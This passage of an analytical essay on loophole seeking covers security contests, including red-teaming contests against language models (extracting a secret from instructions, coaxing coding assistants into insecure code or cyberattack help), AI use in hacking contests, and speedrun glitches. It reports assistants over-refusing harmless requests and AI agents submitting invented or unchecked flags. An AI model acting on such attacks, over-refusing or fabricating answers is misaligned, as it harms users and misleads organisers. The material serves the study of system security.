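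The builders had more experience in programming than in security. They had programmed for about nine years on average, and most of those from the online courses were working professionals, but the typical team had two or three members and no security specialist to consult. Votipka and colleagues recommend having security experts choose the tools and review the code, as some large companies do, because their contestants struggled most with concepts an expert would know. The 60% break rate therefore applies to designers with basic security training who face people much like themselves, and a professional team might do much better.

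The incentives were also artificial. First prize could be $4,000, and the online students needed a good enough score to complete their course, but some teams had little other reason to continue. The builders knew that rivals would attack their programs, so they probably took more care over security than many programmers do at work.

Breakers looked for whatever would earn them the most points. In the gallery contest, most of the breaking points came from ordinary bugs, even though a security flaw was worth up to four times as much, because the task left room for many small errors and the rules allowed ten reports against each program. For the later contests, the organisers simplified the tasks' interfaces and cut the limit to five, and security flaws then made up a larger share of the points. A low count of security flaws may therefore partly reflect what the organisers rewarded.

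### Contests over language models

Organisers have since used the same format for AI systems. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest held with SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. Builders had to stop a language model from revealing a six-character secret in its instructions, and breakers had to extract it. Teams submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44 after checking that the model was still useful. The break rate again depends heavily on what is counted.

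| Unit | Total | Successful for the attackers | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 137,063 | 5,461 | 4% |
| Pairings of an attacking team with a defence | 1,186 | 610 | 51% |
| Attacking teams | 65 | 35 | 54% |
| Defences | 44 | 44 | 100% |

The average pairing involved about 116 chats. If each chat had an independent 4% chance of success, a team that made 116 attempts would break the defence 99% of the time. Teams actually succeeded in only about half the pairings. Some may have given up after a few tries, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that defences and attackers also varied a lot in strength. Every defence was broken by at least one team, but nearly half the attacking teams never broke any, so a designer who had tested a defence against a few of the weaker teams could easily have thought it secure.

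Both models in this contest, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are long outdated. The conditions were also hard on the builders, who had at most 512 characters for each part of a defence and couldn't change anything once the scored attacks had begun. But better models haven't altered the overall result. In the 2026 contest reported by Dziemian and colleagues, people broke all 13 models, which AI companies rather than contestants had built.

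*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 contest between ten university teams. Five teams built coding assistants meant to be safe, the other five built automated attackers, and both sides could adapt between rounds. An attacker scored if it got an assistant to write insecure code or help with a cyberattack. Each of the three tournaments had 5,000 conversations, 200 between each attacker and each assistant.

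The assistants withstood attacks in an average of 69% of conversations in the first tournament, 67% in the second and 73% in the third. Between the first tournament and the last, the number of conversations in which an assistant helped with a cyberattack fell from 587 to 178, but the number that produced insecure code rose slightly, from 967 to 1,039. The attackers had shifted towards insecure code as it became harder to get help with cyberattacks. Sahai and colleagues think insecure code is the harder problem because the assistants have to see subtle differences between safe and unsafe versions of a program, and can't solve it just by learning which requests to refuse.

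Repeated rounds also gave attackers a reason to hold back. The builders trained their assistants on the attacks from earlier tournaments, so a team that used its best technique early helped its opponents prepare for it. The organisers suggest more frequent tournaments, with rankings averaged over several, partly to remove this incentive. If some teams did save their best attacks, the success rates in the earlier rounds were lower than those teams could have achieved. Real loophole seekers have a similar motive, since a loophole is worth more while the designer doesn't know about it.

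### What usefulness costs the designer

A system can be hard to break because it does nothing useful, like a cash machine that never dispenses money. Any contest between builders and breakers must therefore penalize useless systems. Builders design with that penalty in mind, so the break rate depends partly on how severe it is.

At SaTML, organisers used a pass-or-fail check of whether the defended model could still answer general questions and hold a normal conversation. They set lenient thresholds and accepted some defences that made the model slightly worse, but none that made it refuse to talk at all.

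Amazon used a formula. An assistant's score was its success rate in defence multiplied by the fourth power of its usefulness, measured as a fraction of what the original model could do:

score = defence rate × usefulness⁴

In the first tournament, one assistant withstood 87.1% of conversations but kept only 74.66% of its usefulness. Its score was 87.1 × 0.7466⁴, or about 27, which put it fourth out of five, behind an assistant that withstood barely half its conversations but kept all its usefulness. If Amazon had multiplied by usefulness without the exponent, the cautious assistant would have scored 65 and come third. The choice of exponent is somewhat arbitrary, but the teams evidently noticed the penalty, because all five assistants kept more than 93% of their usefulness in the later tournaments.

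In Build It, Break It, Fix It, the points for speed encouraged teams to take security risks. Before the attacks began, programs in C or C++ scored about 113 points more than those in type-safe languages, mostly because they ran faster. A team lost at most 100 points for a security flaw, so it could use C or C++, the riskier choice, have one serious flaw and still come out slightly ahead on average. A second flaw would reverse that. One team switched off a protection that would have detected tampering with its log, and recorded that it did so to "improve performance". Companies make similar choices when customers can see how fast a product is but not how secure it is.

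Making an assistant more secure doesn't always make it much less useful, though. In the last Amazon tournament, the two best assistants withstood 85% and 83% of conversations and kept 99% or more of their usefulness. Sahai and colleagues suggest that security and usefulness may not conflict at all when the task is to avoid insecure code, since an assistant can write a secure program that does what the user wants. The conflict is harder to avoid when a legitimate request looks much like a malicious one. An assistant that refuses both is safer but less useful, and a seeker can exploit one that tries to help with as many requests as possible.

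Usefulness tests can also go out of date. The Amazon organisers had to keep adding harmless requests that resembled the latest attacks, to catch assistants that had started to refuse too much, and they struggled to keep up. They recommended that attacking teams do some of this work in future. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for the second edition adopts a version of this idea by requiring attackers to build simulated ordinary users as well, and by basing part of their score on how useful the resulting applications are.

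## What do capture-the-flag contests show about skill, time and tools?

In most hacking competitions, the organisers prepare the target systems and their defences, and every team attacks them. A team proves it has broken into a system by handing in a "flag", a piece of text hidden inside, so these contests are called "capture the flag". Some have run long enough for their records to show what happened when contestants suddenly got much better tools.

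*To Play or Not to Play* (Schneider, Neef and Koch, 2026) describes the two main formats, drawing on 20 years with a team at the Technical University of Berlin. In a puzzle contest, usually called "Jeopardy-style", organisers write many programs with deliberate flaws, and teams have a day or two to solve as many as they can. In an attack-defence contest, each team gets an identical copy of a machine running about eight flawed services. Teams have to repair their own copies without breaking anything while exploiting the same flaws on their rivals' machines. The organisers plant new flags every round, so teams write programs that repeat their attacks automatically.

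In the puzzle format, seekers compete with one another to find flaws that the puzzle's designer planted for them. If 18% of teams solve a puzzle, that reflects how good the teams are and how hard the designer meant it to be. It doesn't show how often they could break into a system, such as a bank's, whose builder had tried to leave no flaws. Contestants also know that there is something to find, so they don't have to wonder whether to give up. Attack-defence contests are closer to real security work because teams have to protect something, but the organisers planted those flaws too.

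Puzzles are more useful for tracking loophole seekers over time. If organisers keep the difficulty about the same from year to year, a jump in results must come from the contestants or their tools.

### The jump at picoCTF

Carnegie Mellon University's picoCTF is a puzzle contest aimed mainly at students but open to anyone. In 2026, it drew 14,286 people in 2,978 teams. Kearns, Jones and colleagues, who work on the platform, compared six years of its records in *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026). They looked most closely at the teams ranked 6th to 50th, which are serious competitors but not the very best.

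| Year | Hard puzzles solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th place | Leading teams that finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 | 18% |

The 2022 contest had more puzzles than the others, so its points gap isn't comparable with theirs. Contests lasted 14 days until 2024 and ten days after that, which makes the 2026 results more striking.

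The median time before any team solved a hard puzzle fell from around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. The mean in 2026 was 29 minutes, so a few puzzles must have taken much longer than the rest. These times depend on the fastest of thousands of teams, but ordinary teams improved as well. The solve rate for hard puzzles across all teams rose from 5–7% in earlier years to above 18%. Half of American middle and high school teams solved at least one, up from about a fifth the year before.

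Newcomers are especially informative because they haven't learned anything from the platform yet. Between 20% and 26% of active first-time contestants solved a hard puzzle in 2021, 2023 and 2024, compared with nearly half in 2026.

The table shows little warning of the change, which is worrying for anyone who sets rules. In 2026, every team in the top 50 solved all the hard puzzles, yet the 2025 row looks much like those for 2023 and 2024. Kearns and colleagues saw early signs in 2025 that scores were bunching together, but an organiser who used that year's row to judge whether the hard puzzles were hard enough would have concluded that they were.

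### How much of the jump was AI?

The platform can't monitor what contestants do on their own computers, so Kearns and colleagues inferred the role of AI from the pattern of results. They considered three other explanations, including easier puzzles and leaked flags. They say that the difficulty was stable, though this relies on their own judgement, and that kinds of flaw that had once taken days to exploit now took minutes. Past leaks produced a delayed burst of correct answers from weaker teams, whereas in 2026 the fast answers began as soon as the contest opened, and the scores bunched at the top.

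Their case against the remaining explanation, an influx of stronger contestants, is weaker. They argue that more talent would have raised performance evenly, yet 84% of contestants who returned before AI tools were widely available improved their percentile rank, compared with 41% of those whose second contest fell after 2023. But percentile rank is relative, so strong newcomers would push returning contestants down the rankings whether their strength came from AI or from talent. An influx of talent is still implausible, because the change was so large and sudden, and appeared among schoolchildren and the global elite in the same year.

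Kearns and colleagues conclude only that AI is the most plausible main cause. They can't tell how much any team used it, or whether a contestant who obtained a solution also understood it. But they have some direct evidence of AI use. The logs contain wrong answers submitted faster than a person could type them, and several contestants wrote in to say that their AI agents had found fake flags online and submitted them unchecked.

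Better evidence comes from a contest that banned the use of AI to solve puzzles. In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie (2026), who led the puzzle design, reports that about 800 teams entered RITSEC's 2026 contest and the organisers disqualified just over 100. The clearest sign of AI use was an invented flag, because AI systems that can't solve a puzzle often make up a plausible answer, and some contestants submitted these without noticing. Of the world's 50 top-ranked teams, 36 took part, and the organisers disqualified all but eight of them. The organisers mostly checked teams near the top of the scoreboard, so the disqualifications are weak evidence about AI use in the rest of the field. But they show that most of the leading teams present, who presumably needed the help least, had members who used AI despite the ban.

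One contestant's results suggest how much AI helped. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), from the security company Include Security, describes a San Francisco contest in which its author, playing alone, finished fifth in 2025. The author used AI in 2026 and estimated that they would have come about 75th without it. Sixteen teams solved every puzzle in 2026, while only one had come close the year before.

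### What happens to a test that everyone passes

The Elo formula shows how easily a maximum score can hide a large difference in ability between teams. Suppose each puzzle has a rating, as if it were an opponent, and a team is rated 800 points above each of ten puzzles. The odds are 100 to 1 that it solves any given puzzle, so it gets a perfect score about 91% of the time. A team rated another 400 points higher gets a perfect score 99% of the time. The odds would be 10 to 1 that the stronger team beats the weaker one in a direct contest, but on these puzzles they would tie about nine times out of ten. A perfect score therefore sets only a lower limit on a team's ability. After 2026, picoCTF's organisers know that their best contestants are better than the puzzles, but not by how much.

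Organisers usually break ties by speed, so ties make speed part of what the contest measures. At picoCTF, the top 50 teams had identical scores, so completion time decided their ranks. A writer for Include Security found that winning in San Francisco now took more agents, better agents and faster computers, all of which cost money. Schneider and colleagues expect the same trend to widen the gap between well-funded teams and student teams. Speed had already decided a tie between AI entrants in a 2025 contest. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that its agent solved 19 of 20 puzzles and beat an AI rival with the same score because it captured its last flag 30 minutes earlier.

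The ceiling affects only the top of the field. At picoCTF, more than four-fifths of possible attempts on hard puzzles still ended without a solution, so the contest still separates middling teams from weak ones. But designers can no longer learn much from it about the strongest seekers, who matter most to them. Recent records are also less useful as evidence of human ability. In *The CTF scene is dead*, kabir (2026), a repeat winner of Australia's largest contest, argues that the scoreboard no longer measures human skill cleanly. Results from before 2023 would be better evidence of what people can do unaided.

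### Teams with and without AI at NeuroGrid

Ideally, researchers would measure how much AI adds at different skill levels by comparing teams with and without it on the same puzzles. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, did this in November 2025 with a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid. People entered either a version for human-supervised AI agents or one for humans only. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 AI teams with 958 human teams on 36 puzzles.

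The company's main result is that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams. The ratio falls to 2.84 among each side's top quarter of teams, 2.3 among the top tenth and 1.69 among the top twentieth. The best human team solved all 36 puzzles, and the best AI team solved 32.

A more familiar method would give a smaller number than 3.2. Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' solve rate for each puzzle and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to puzzles that hardly any humans solved. Suppose that 50% of AI teams and 25% of human teams solve one puzzle, and that 4% and 0.5% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 8, so their average is 5, although the AI teams solved only about twice as many puzzles per team. The human solve rates also include many teams that tried a puzzle or two and solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one puzzle,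 the AI teams solved 27% of the puzzles and the human teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7.

The narrowing at the top probably means that AI adds less for people who are already skilled, but the limit on how many puzzles a team can solve may explain some of it. If a human team solves half the puzzles, an AI team can solve at most twice as many. The top 5% also includes only six AI teams, compared with about 48 human teams. Teams chose which version to enter, so the AI entrants may have differed from the others in experience or enthusiasm.

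AI's advantage was largest on puzzles of medium difficulty, at 3.89 times, and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. The top human team solved all three of the puzzles that no AI team solved, according to *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025). 0ca, whose agents came fifth, mostly just started the agents and urged them on when they gave up. To save money, 0ca began with a free model and tried one of the stronger agents only on the last day, when it solved four more puzzles, two of them hard. So the AI results partly reflect how much entrants were willing to spend.

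Skill made more difference to speed. Among the top 5% of teams, AI teams solved puzzles about four times as fast as human teams. According to SecurityBrief US, the weaker AI teams took 12.5% longer than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Sources disagree about the field as a whole. Hack The Box puts the AI teams 43% ahead, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average.

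Hack The Box also runs an annual contest for companies' security teams. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, its report on the contest, says that two teams solved every puzzle in 2024, three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The median solve came 26.1 hours into the contest in 2024, 16.3 hours in 2025 and 13.8 hours in 2026. Most of the gain in speed therefore came in 2025, a year before the jump in perfect scores. The company says it can't isolate a cause, because the puzzles, the contestants and their preparation also changed.

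In 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams in this contest had a registered AI agent, compared with 33 of the top 100. This is consistent with strong teams adopting AI first, but it doesn't show that AI made them strong. Registered agents scored 4.6% of the points, which may greatly understate AI's contribution because people could submit a chatbot's answers from ordinary accounts.

### People as the bottleneck

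In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) watched people use AI during a contest. The researchers, from IBM and the university William & Mary, ran a 24-hour event with 17 new puzzles. They gave 41 of the 95 contestants a chat assistant that recorded their conversations. They also ran four autonomous agents on the same puzzles, each with the three Claude models that the assistant offered.

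The best agent solved 12 puzzles and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in fees. Most people with access to the same models did much worse.

Tang and colleagues blame the way people used the assistant. Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work by trial and error with the AI, but in practice they most often pasted in the whole puzzle and asked for a solution. They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands it suggested. Participants with little AI experience succeeded in 27% of their tasks, compared with 62% for those with more experience. Some of the weakest contestants repeatedly asked for the whole answer, hoping to get lucky, and this worked only 13% of the time.

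However, the chat window was probably part of the problem. Contestants typically ran a suggested command and pasted the result back, with a median delay of 23 seconds, while the best agents could run commands and install software themselves. When Anthropic entered its model Claude in picoCTF in 2025, it likewise found that Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher was typing the puzzles into a chat, and did far better once it could use hacking tools directly.

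The study's evidence that AI skill can make up for missing security skill is also weak. Of the contestants who knew little about security but a lot about AI, 64% got middling or high scores, while 85% of those who knew little about either solved at most one puzzle. But the groups were small, and the researchers measured AI expertise by how many security puzzles people said they had solved with AI, so those rated as AI experts also had more practice at security puzzles.

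The quality of the tools mattered at least as much as the people. The best agent's score fell from 4,900 to 1,100 with an older, weaker model. Another agent had the best model but a more restrictive set of tools, and it solved only three puzzles instead of 12.

A little human help still improved the best agent. Its developers helped it solve two of the five puzzles it had failed, which raised its score to 5,700, enough for first place. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen it didn't have. A person with experience of such programs told it to read the code instead. The comparison with the human teams is unfair, because they had no chance to return to their failures with an expert. But the result does suggest that human skill was still useful, mainly for noticing that an approach was hopeless and knowing what to try next.

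### Harder puzzles and live opponents

Tools have replaced skill much more completely on easy and medium puzzles than on hard ones. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude finished in the top 3% at picoCTF but solved nothing at PlaidCTF or in the qualifier for DEF CON, two of the most difficult contests. About 70% of PlaidCTF's human teams also solved nothing. At another contest, for technology companies, Claude solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and was briefly fourth. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th, while the best human teams benefited much more from the extra time.

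The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gives a more precise estimate of this limit from a 2025 contest with nearly 18,000 human players. AI agents had a 50% chance of solving puzzles that took top human teams about 78 minutes. The best agent beat about 90% of the teams but solved only 20 of the 62 puzzles, partly because many required interacting with other machines.

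The limit has since moved a long way. In April 2026, Include Security reported that AI couldn't solve most puzzles at the hardest contests by itself, and that those puzzles decided who won. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that an AI entrant came 18th in July 2026 in the general division of the finals of Codegate, a major contest in Seoul. The winners owed much of their success to how they combined several AI models. Skilled people using AI beat AI working alone, but this doesn't show that people could have beaten it without AI.

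AI has also done less well at defending a network against live attackers, where the job is to keep services running rather than find a flaw. An all-AI team entered by Anthropic finished seventh of 11 in the American collegiate defence final in April 2026. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that the AI team could use up to 32 agents, while each student team had eight people. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because two veteran hackers concentrated on the AI team while their colleagues attacked the students. Those two also relied heavily on AI. While one of them was at lunch, an agent detected new software on the defenders' network, found its default password and broke in.

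None of these results reliably shows what AI can't do now. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built for testing AI hackers. Like picoCTF's hard puzzles, that test can now set only a lower limit on the ability of the models that beat it.

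## What does speedrunning show about how long loopholes stay hidden?

Speedrunning can show how long a loophole might survive a patient search, which hacking contests can't do because they end after days or weeks. Speedrunners race through video games and post their times on public leaderboards, usually with a video. Few other rule systems have been searched for as long and as openly as some of these games. Some communities have searched the same game for more than 20 years, mostly without pay, on cartridges that the designers can't update.

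In the "Any%" category, a player only has to reach the ending. Players walk through walls, ignore the plot and corrupt the console's memory to get there. *Code is Law* (Hemmingsen, 2020) argues that they treat the game's code as the physics of its world rather than as a set of rules. Nobody can break a law of physics, so if the code lets a character through a wall, going through it is fair. Hemmingsen compares this to the Fosbury Flop, a high-jump technique that used ordinary physics in a way other jumpers hadn't thought of. Most speedrunning glitches are therefore close to pure loopholes.

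Speedrunners' search for loopholes is large but very uneven. Guinness World Records' *Speedrun.com* lists more than 3.7 million runs of over 34,000 games on the main leaderboard site, but Hemmingsen noted in 2020 that most games had only one or two active runners. In those games, a loophole can stay hidden because almost nobody is looking for it.

### The main skips in Ocarina of Time

In Nintendo's 1998 game *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, the hero, Link, collects three stones as a child, opens the Door of Time, becomes an adult, earns a set of medallions and defeats the villain Ganon. This usually takes 20 to 30 hours, according to Kotaku. Ray's *The Heartbreaking History of Speedrunning in ‘Ocarina of Time’* traces the record time from about seven hours in the early 2000s to 17 minutes in 2018, and Kotaku reports what happened in 2020.

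| Found | What the designers intended | What the code allowed | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2006 | Link earns all the medallions before entering Ganon's castle | The game checks for only two of them | From just under 5 hours to under 3½, later under 3 |
| April 2007 | Link earns those two by beating temples | A bottle on the wrong button writes them into the inventory | About 1 hour 20 minutes by late 2008 |
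| 2008 | Three stones open the Door of Time | Link can slip through the closed door | 54:02 by early 2012 |
| February 2012 | A portal takes Link out of a finished dungeon | Interrupting it sends him elsewhere, even to the last part of the game | 34:59 by April 2012 |
| 2015 | Link gets a bottle from a side quest | Running past a chest turns an item he is owed into a bottle | From 18:10 in 2014 to 17:04 in September 2018 |
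| January 2020 | Link beats Ganon to reach the credits | The player can overwrite memory and jump to the credits | From 16:58 to 12:59 that month, then 7:48 |

The 2007 skip shows how such loopholes work. A bottle normally goes on one of three "C" buttons. When its contents change, the game counts a fixed number of slots from that button to find where to record the change. Players found a way to put a bottle on the B button, which is meant for the sword. Starting from B, the same count lands on a C button, and the game uses the item there to decide where in the inventory to write. If that item is a certain broken sword, the game overwrites the list of medallions. Every instruction runs as coded, but the designers had assumed that nobody would ever have a bottle on B.

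Players were writing about a glitch that duplicated bottles within about a year of release. They took roughly eight to 13 years to find the skips that removed most of the game, and 21 years to find the jump to the credits. According to Guinness World Records' *Fastest Any% completion of Zelda*, the record by 11 May 2023 was 3 minutes 50.95 seconds, about a hundredth of the length of the early seven-hour runs. GamesRadar+'s *After 28 years, new Zelda* reports that in October 2026 players found another glitch in the original game, which lets them beat two bosses without the items they normally need.

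### Why some took so long

Part of the delay came from the players' own rules. Twin Galaxies, the early authority on records, banned glitches, so runners couldn't use the ones they knew. The history of records therefore shows when runners started to use a loophole, which may be years after they found it.

Many loopholes also depended on earlier discoveries. Players developed the jump to the credits from a memory trick they had first used to change the contents of treasure chests. Without that trick, they would have had to find both steps at once.

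A discovery in *Ocarina of Time* in January 2024 shows how long people can overlook a loophole even when a clue is in public view. It came in the game's most competitive speedrunning category, which bans the memory trick behind the 2020 credits warp. The category had 1,135 recorded runners, according to Zelda Dungeon's *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes*, and its fastest route had stood since 2012. In 2017, the runner Daniel Baamonde, known as DannyB, used a 2009 glitch to make several copies of a dungeon room. Link fell through the floor and the game crashed. Seven years later, another runner guessed that the same corruption could connect that dungeon to Ganon's tower. Baamonde found the connection in three minutes, according to GamesRadar+'s *After 12 years, Zelda speedrunners just made Ocarina of Time's most popular*, and runners soon cut 70 seconds from the 12:57 record.

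The search took almost no time once someone had the idea. A thousand runners had not thought of it, so more people like them might not have helped much. Someone who understood the code better might have seen what the video meant in 2017, and the old route would then have lasted five years instead of 12.

Players have also underestimated how much was left to find. In 2020, Baamonde told Kotaku that eight minutes might be the last whole-minute barrier to fall, and three years later the record was below four minutes. An author at TASVideos says everyone had expected the 2012 route to remain the fastest. These examples show that people who know a system extremely well can wrongly believe little is left to find, but not how often runners are wrong, because people tend to remember failed forecasts.

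Scully-Blaker observes in *A Practiced Practice* that runners often end up knowing how a game works better than its designers do. This advantage came mostly from time and numbers, so the players didn't have to be better programmers than Nintendo's staff. They had decades, shared their findings and could test anything. The designers had to finish the game, and they had little reason to stop somebody playing alone from getting around the plot.

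Nintendo's remake of *Ocarina of Time*, released in November 2026, shows how much faster experienced seekers can find loopholes. *Speedrunners Are Breaking Ocarina Of Time Remake In Wild Ways* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that within days, players found they could jump endlessly in mid-air by switching items. The comparison with the 1998 original is imperfect, because the remake has new code and a new jump button, and far more people were looking for glitches. But many of them already knew what kinds of mistake to look for.

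This time the designer could respond, and Nintendo removed the endless jump in less than three weeks, according to Gaming Reinvented's *Ocarina of Time Remake Update Fixes Speedrun Tech* (2026). An update on 1 December closed another promising route by reducing the distance at which a shopkeeper would talk to Link. The official notes mentioned only an unrelated bug. The fan site estimates in *Ocarina of Time Update Patches More Speedrun Tech* (2026) that the previous update had already disabled about 80% of the tricks runners relied on. It also advises runners to put off updating. A repair works only if people have to use the repaired version, and speedrunners have always chosen whichever release suits them.

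### Knowing a loophole and being able to use it

In a tool-assisted run, software enters the button presses one video frame at a time. This removes the limits of human reflexes, so the run shows what the known loopholes make possible. The difference between a tool-assisted time and the human record roughly measures how much time people lose because they can't perform the tricks perfectly.

The credits warp went unnoticed for 21 years, but people learned to use it in less than three weeks. A glitch hunter called MrCheeze found it with tools on 3 January 2020, when it wasn't clear that a person could perform it. MrCheeze reproduced it on a real console on 15 January, according to Phenixx Gaming's *Ocarina of Time World Speedrun Records Get Smashed* (2020), and within days human runners had broken the record with it.

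Players often find ways around their own physical limits. Runners once thought that finishing *Super Mario 64* without collecting any stars required tools. In 2011, a player did it in 6 minutes 41 seconds by repeatedly pausing the game to time each button press. In *Ocarina of Time*, one trick for passing through a door near the end worked only about 8% of the time until a runner found a way to line Link up exactly. The trick was still difficult after that, but it no longer depended on luck.

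Tools make more difference in some games than in others. In June 2014, the human record for *Super Mario Bros.* was 4:57.69 and the best tool-assisted time was 4:57.31, so people had almost nothing left to gain from better execution. In *Submission #9546*, Eumeus14 timed a tool-assisted run of *Majora's Mask*, the sequel to *Ocarina of Time*, by the same method as the human record and found it was 17 minutes, or about 11%, faster. That game takes well over two hours even without mistakes, which leaves many more chances to lose time.

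Tools can only perform tricks that somebody has thought of, and a new loophole lowers both the human and the tool-assisted times, so a small difference between them doesn't mean that few loopholes remain. An AI system that operates software directly would have much of the precision of these tools from the start, so a designer shouldn't count on a loophole being too awkward to use.

### How records improve

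Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, measured how much each new record improved on the last. They took the 100 most popular games on Speedrun.com and kept every category with at least 50 world records, which left 25 categories and 1,731 records. Their model is

log(log(R_t / R_{t+1})) = α + β log(t) + ε

Here R_t is the t-th record time in a category and ε is random variation. α sets the size of the first improvement, and β sets how quickly later ones shrink. Fitted to the first 50 records in each category, α averages −2.484 and β averages −0.934. Without the random part, this becomes

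log(R_t / R_{t+1}) = e^(−2.484) × t^(−0.934) ≈ 0.083 × t^(−0.934)

For the first record, t is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.083, so the second record is e^(−0.083), or 92%, of the first, an improvement of 8%. For the tenth record, the right-hand side is about 0.0097, so the next improvement is about 1%. If the first record were an hour, the second would typically be nearly five minutes faster. The tenth would be about 47 minutes, and the eleventh would be only 27 seconds faster than the tenth.

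The random part is large enough that when the model predicts an improvement of 1%, the actual one could easily be anywhere from about 0.1% to 7%. The model still forecast later records better than assuming nothing would change, with an average error of 0.59% instead of 0.77%. The worst errors came from a few very large improvements, which none of the models Erdil and Sevilla tried could predict well.

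A few of the 25 categories also had a trend break, where slow progress suddenly became fast. None clearly had two, so there was too little data to model these breaks. Ocarina of Time illustrates such a change. Its record fell by six seconds between September 2018 and the middle of 2019, from 17:04 to 16:58, and then by four minutes in January 2020. Nobody could have predicted that drop from the earlier times. Such breaks matter more to a designer than the trend does, because one large loophole can do more damage than dozens of small ones.

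The fitted curve doesn't show where records will stop. If β is below −1, record times level off above zero. If it is −1 or higher, they keep falling towards zero, which is impossible in a real game. The 95% confidence interval for the average β runs from −1.011 to −0.858, so the data are consistent with both. Estimating how many flaws remain undiscovered requires other methods.

Erdil and Sevilla ruled out one simple explanation of the pattern, that players make attempts of the same quality at a steady rate until one happens to beat the record. If that were so, a record among the best 10% of attempts would take about ten tries to beat. The new record would be around the best 5%, so the next would take about 20. In the long run, each wait would average about 2.7 times the one before. But the actual waits stayed constant or grew slowly. Growing numbers of players may explain some of this, but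 presumably the players also learned from one another and found better routes.

The sample favours games in which people kept breaking records. A wider sample of 53 categories from the 1,000 most popular games gave similar results, but each category also needed 50 records to be included. If someone found a game's best loophole in its first week, the game might never reach 50 records.

Time saved is also a poor measure of how many loopholes runners have found. Many records come from practice, luck or equipment. Ocarina runners saved minutes by switching to the Japanese version, whose text is quicker to skip, and later to a Chinese console with even faster text. Loopholes that save no time don't appear in the records. The glitch from October 2026 may save no time in some categories, since its setup can take longer than the fight it shortens. So the power law describes how quickly a community's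 times improve, and only indirectly how quickly it runs out of loopholes.

### When seekers write the rules

Speedrunners also have to write rules for their races. When a glitch ruins a popular race, they usually create another category, so that one allows the glitch and the other bans it. Hemmingsen points out that even the most permissive categories forbid hacking the game or modifying the hardware.

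Speedrunners don't always agree on what to allow. In early 2020, one route through Ocarina of Time required precise input from two controllers at once, and some runners used rubber bands to hold a control stick in place. The community took these runs off the leaderboard while it held a vote. Of 72 voters, 54 accepted tools such as rubber bands, and 52 accepted starting a run with the inputs already held. The rule makers knew the game as well as anybody, but by the time the result came in, players had found a route that needed neither and had used it to finish in under eight minutes.

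The hardest category to define is "glitchless", in which players are supposed to win without relying on bugs. Ricksand examines why in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*. In Ocarina of Time, running backwards is faster than running forwards, and letting Link die can be a quick way to travel. Neither is a programming error, but the designers didn't intend people to play that way. Ricksand uses the YouTuber EZScape's distinction, in which a glitch is an unintended mechanic with an unintended result, and an exploit is an intended mechanic with an unintended result. Players must still decide which exploits to allow.

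Ricksand tests three theories from the philosophy of sport and finds problems with each. If the code is the rule book, every glitch is legal, and so are the cheat codes that programmers put in. If the rules are whatever players agree on, a run can be valid one year and invalid the next only because the agreement changed. Judging each mechanic by its purpose in normal play would ban glitches, but it would also ban many exploits that runners accept, such as dying on purpose to avoid a walk. Ricksand prefers to judge techniques by whether they make sense within the game's fictional world, but concedes that this doesn't settle every case either.

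The Ocarina community votes and publishes lists of allowed and banned techniques. The glitchless rules for Majora's Mask just ban a list of more than 20 named techniques, so, read literally, they permit any new glitch until someone adds it. The people writing these rules are some of the most experienced loophole seekers in the world and know the game in detail, but they still haven't found a general definition that can replace a list.

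Ricksand also questions whether glitches are always loopholes. The game continually checks Link's position to stop him at walls, and a player who passes through one exploits a gap in that check. This resembles avoiding detection, which one definition of cheating in sport includes. Hemmingsen would reply that the code never prohibited anything, since it either stops Link or doesn't. The right description depends on whether the rule is what the code does or what the designer wanted it to do.

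### Faked runs

Runners can also secretly break the community's own rules, which is plainly evasion. Yoo and Kim (2025), in *Tracer*, collect such cases and propose a checklist for catching them. Cheaters usually edit the best parts of several attempts into one video. An edited run of the game *Diablo* went unexposed for 15 years, until experts showed that its combination of maps and quests was impossible. One of the leading Ocarina runners of the early 2000s also faked times by editing, according to Ray.

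Some of the fakers were respected players. One well-known *Guitar Hero* player slowed the game down, sped up the recording and received nearly $3,000 in prizes that other fans had offered for difficult songs. In 2020, *Minecraft* moderators calculated that a famous streamer's luck with random items was implausibly good. The streamer denied cheating but later admitted playing a modified version of the game.

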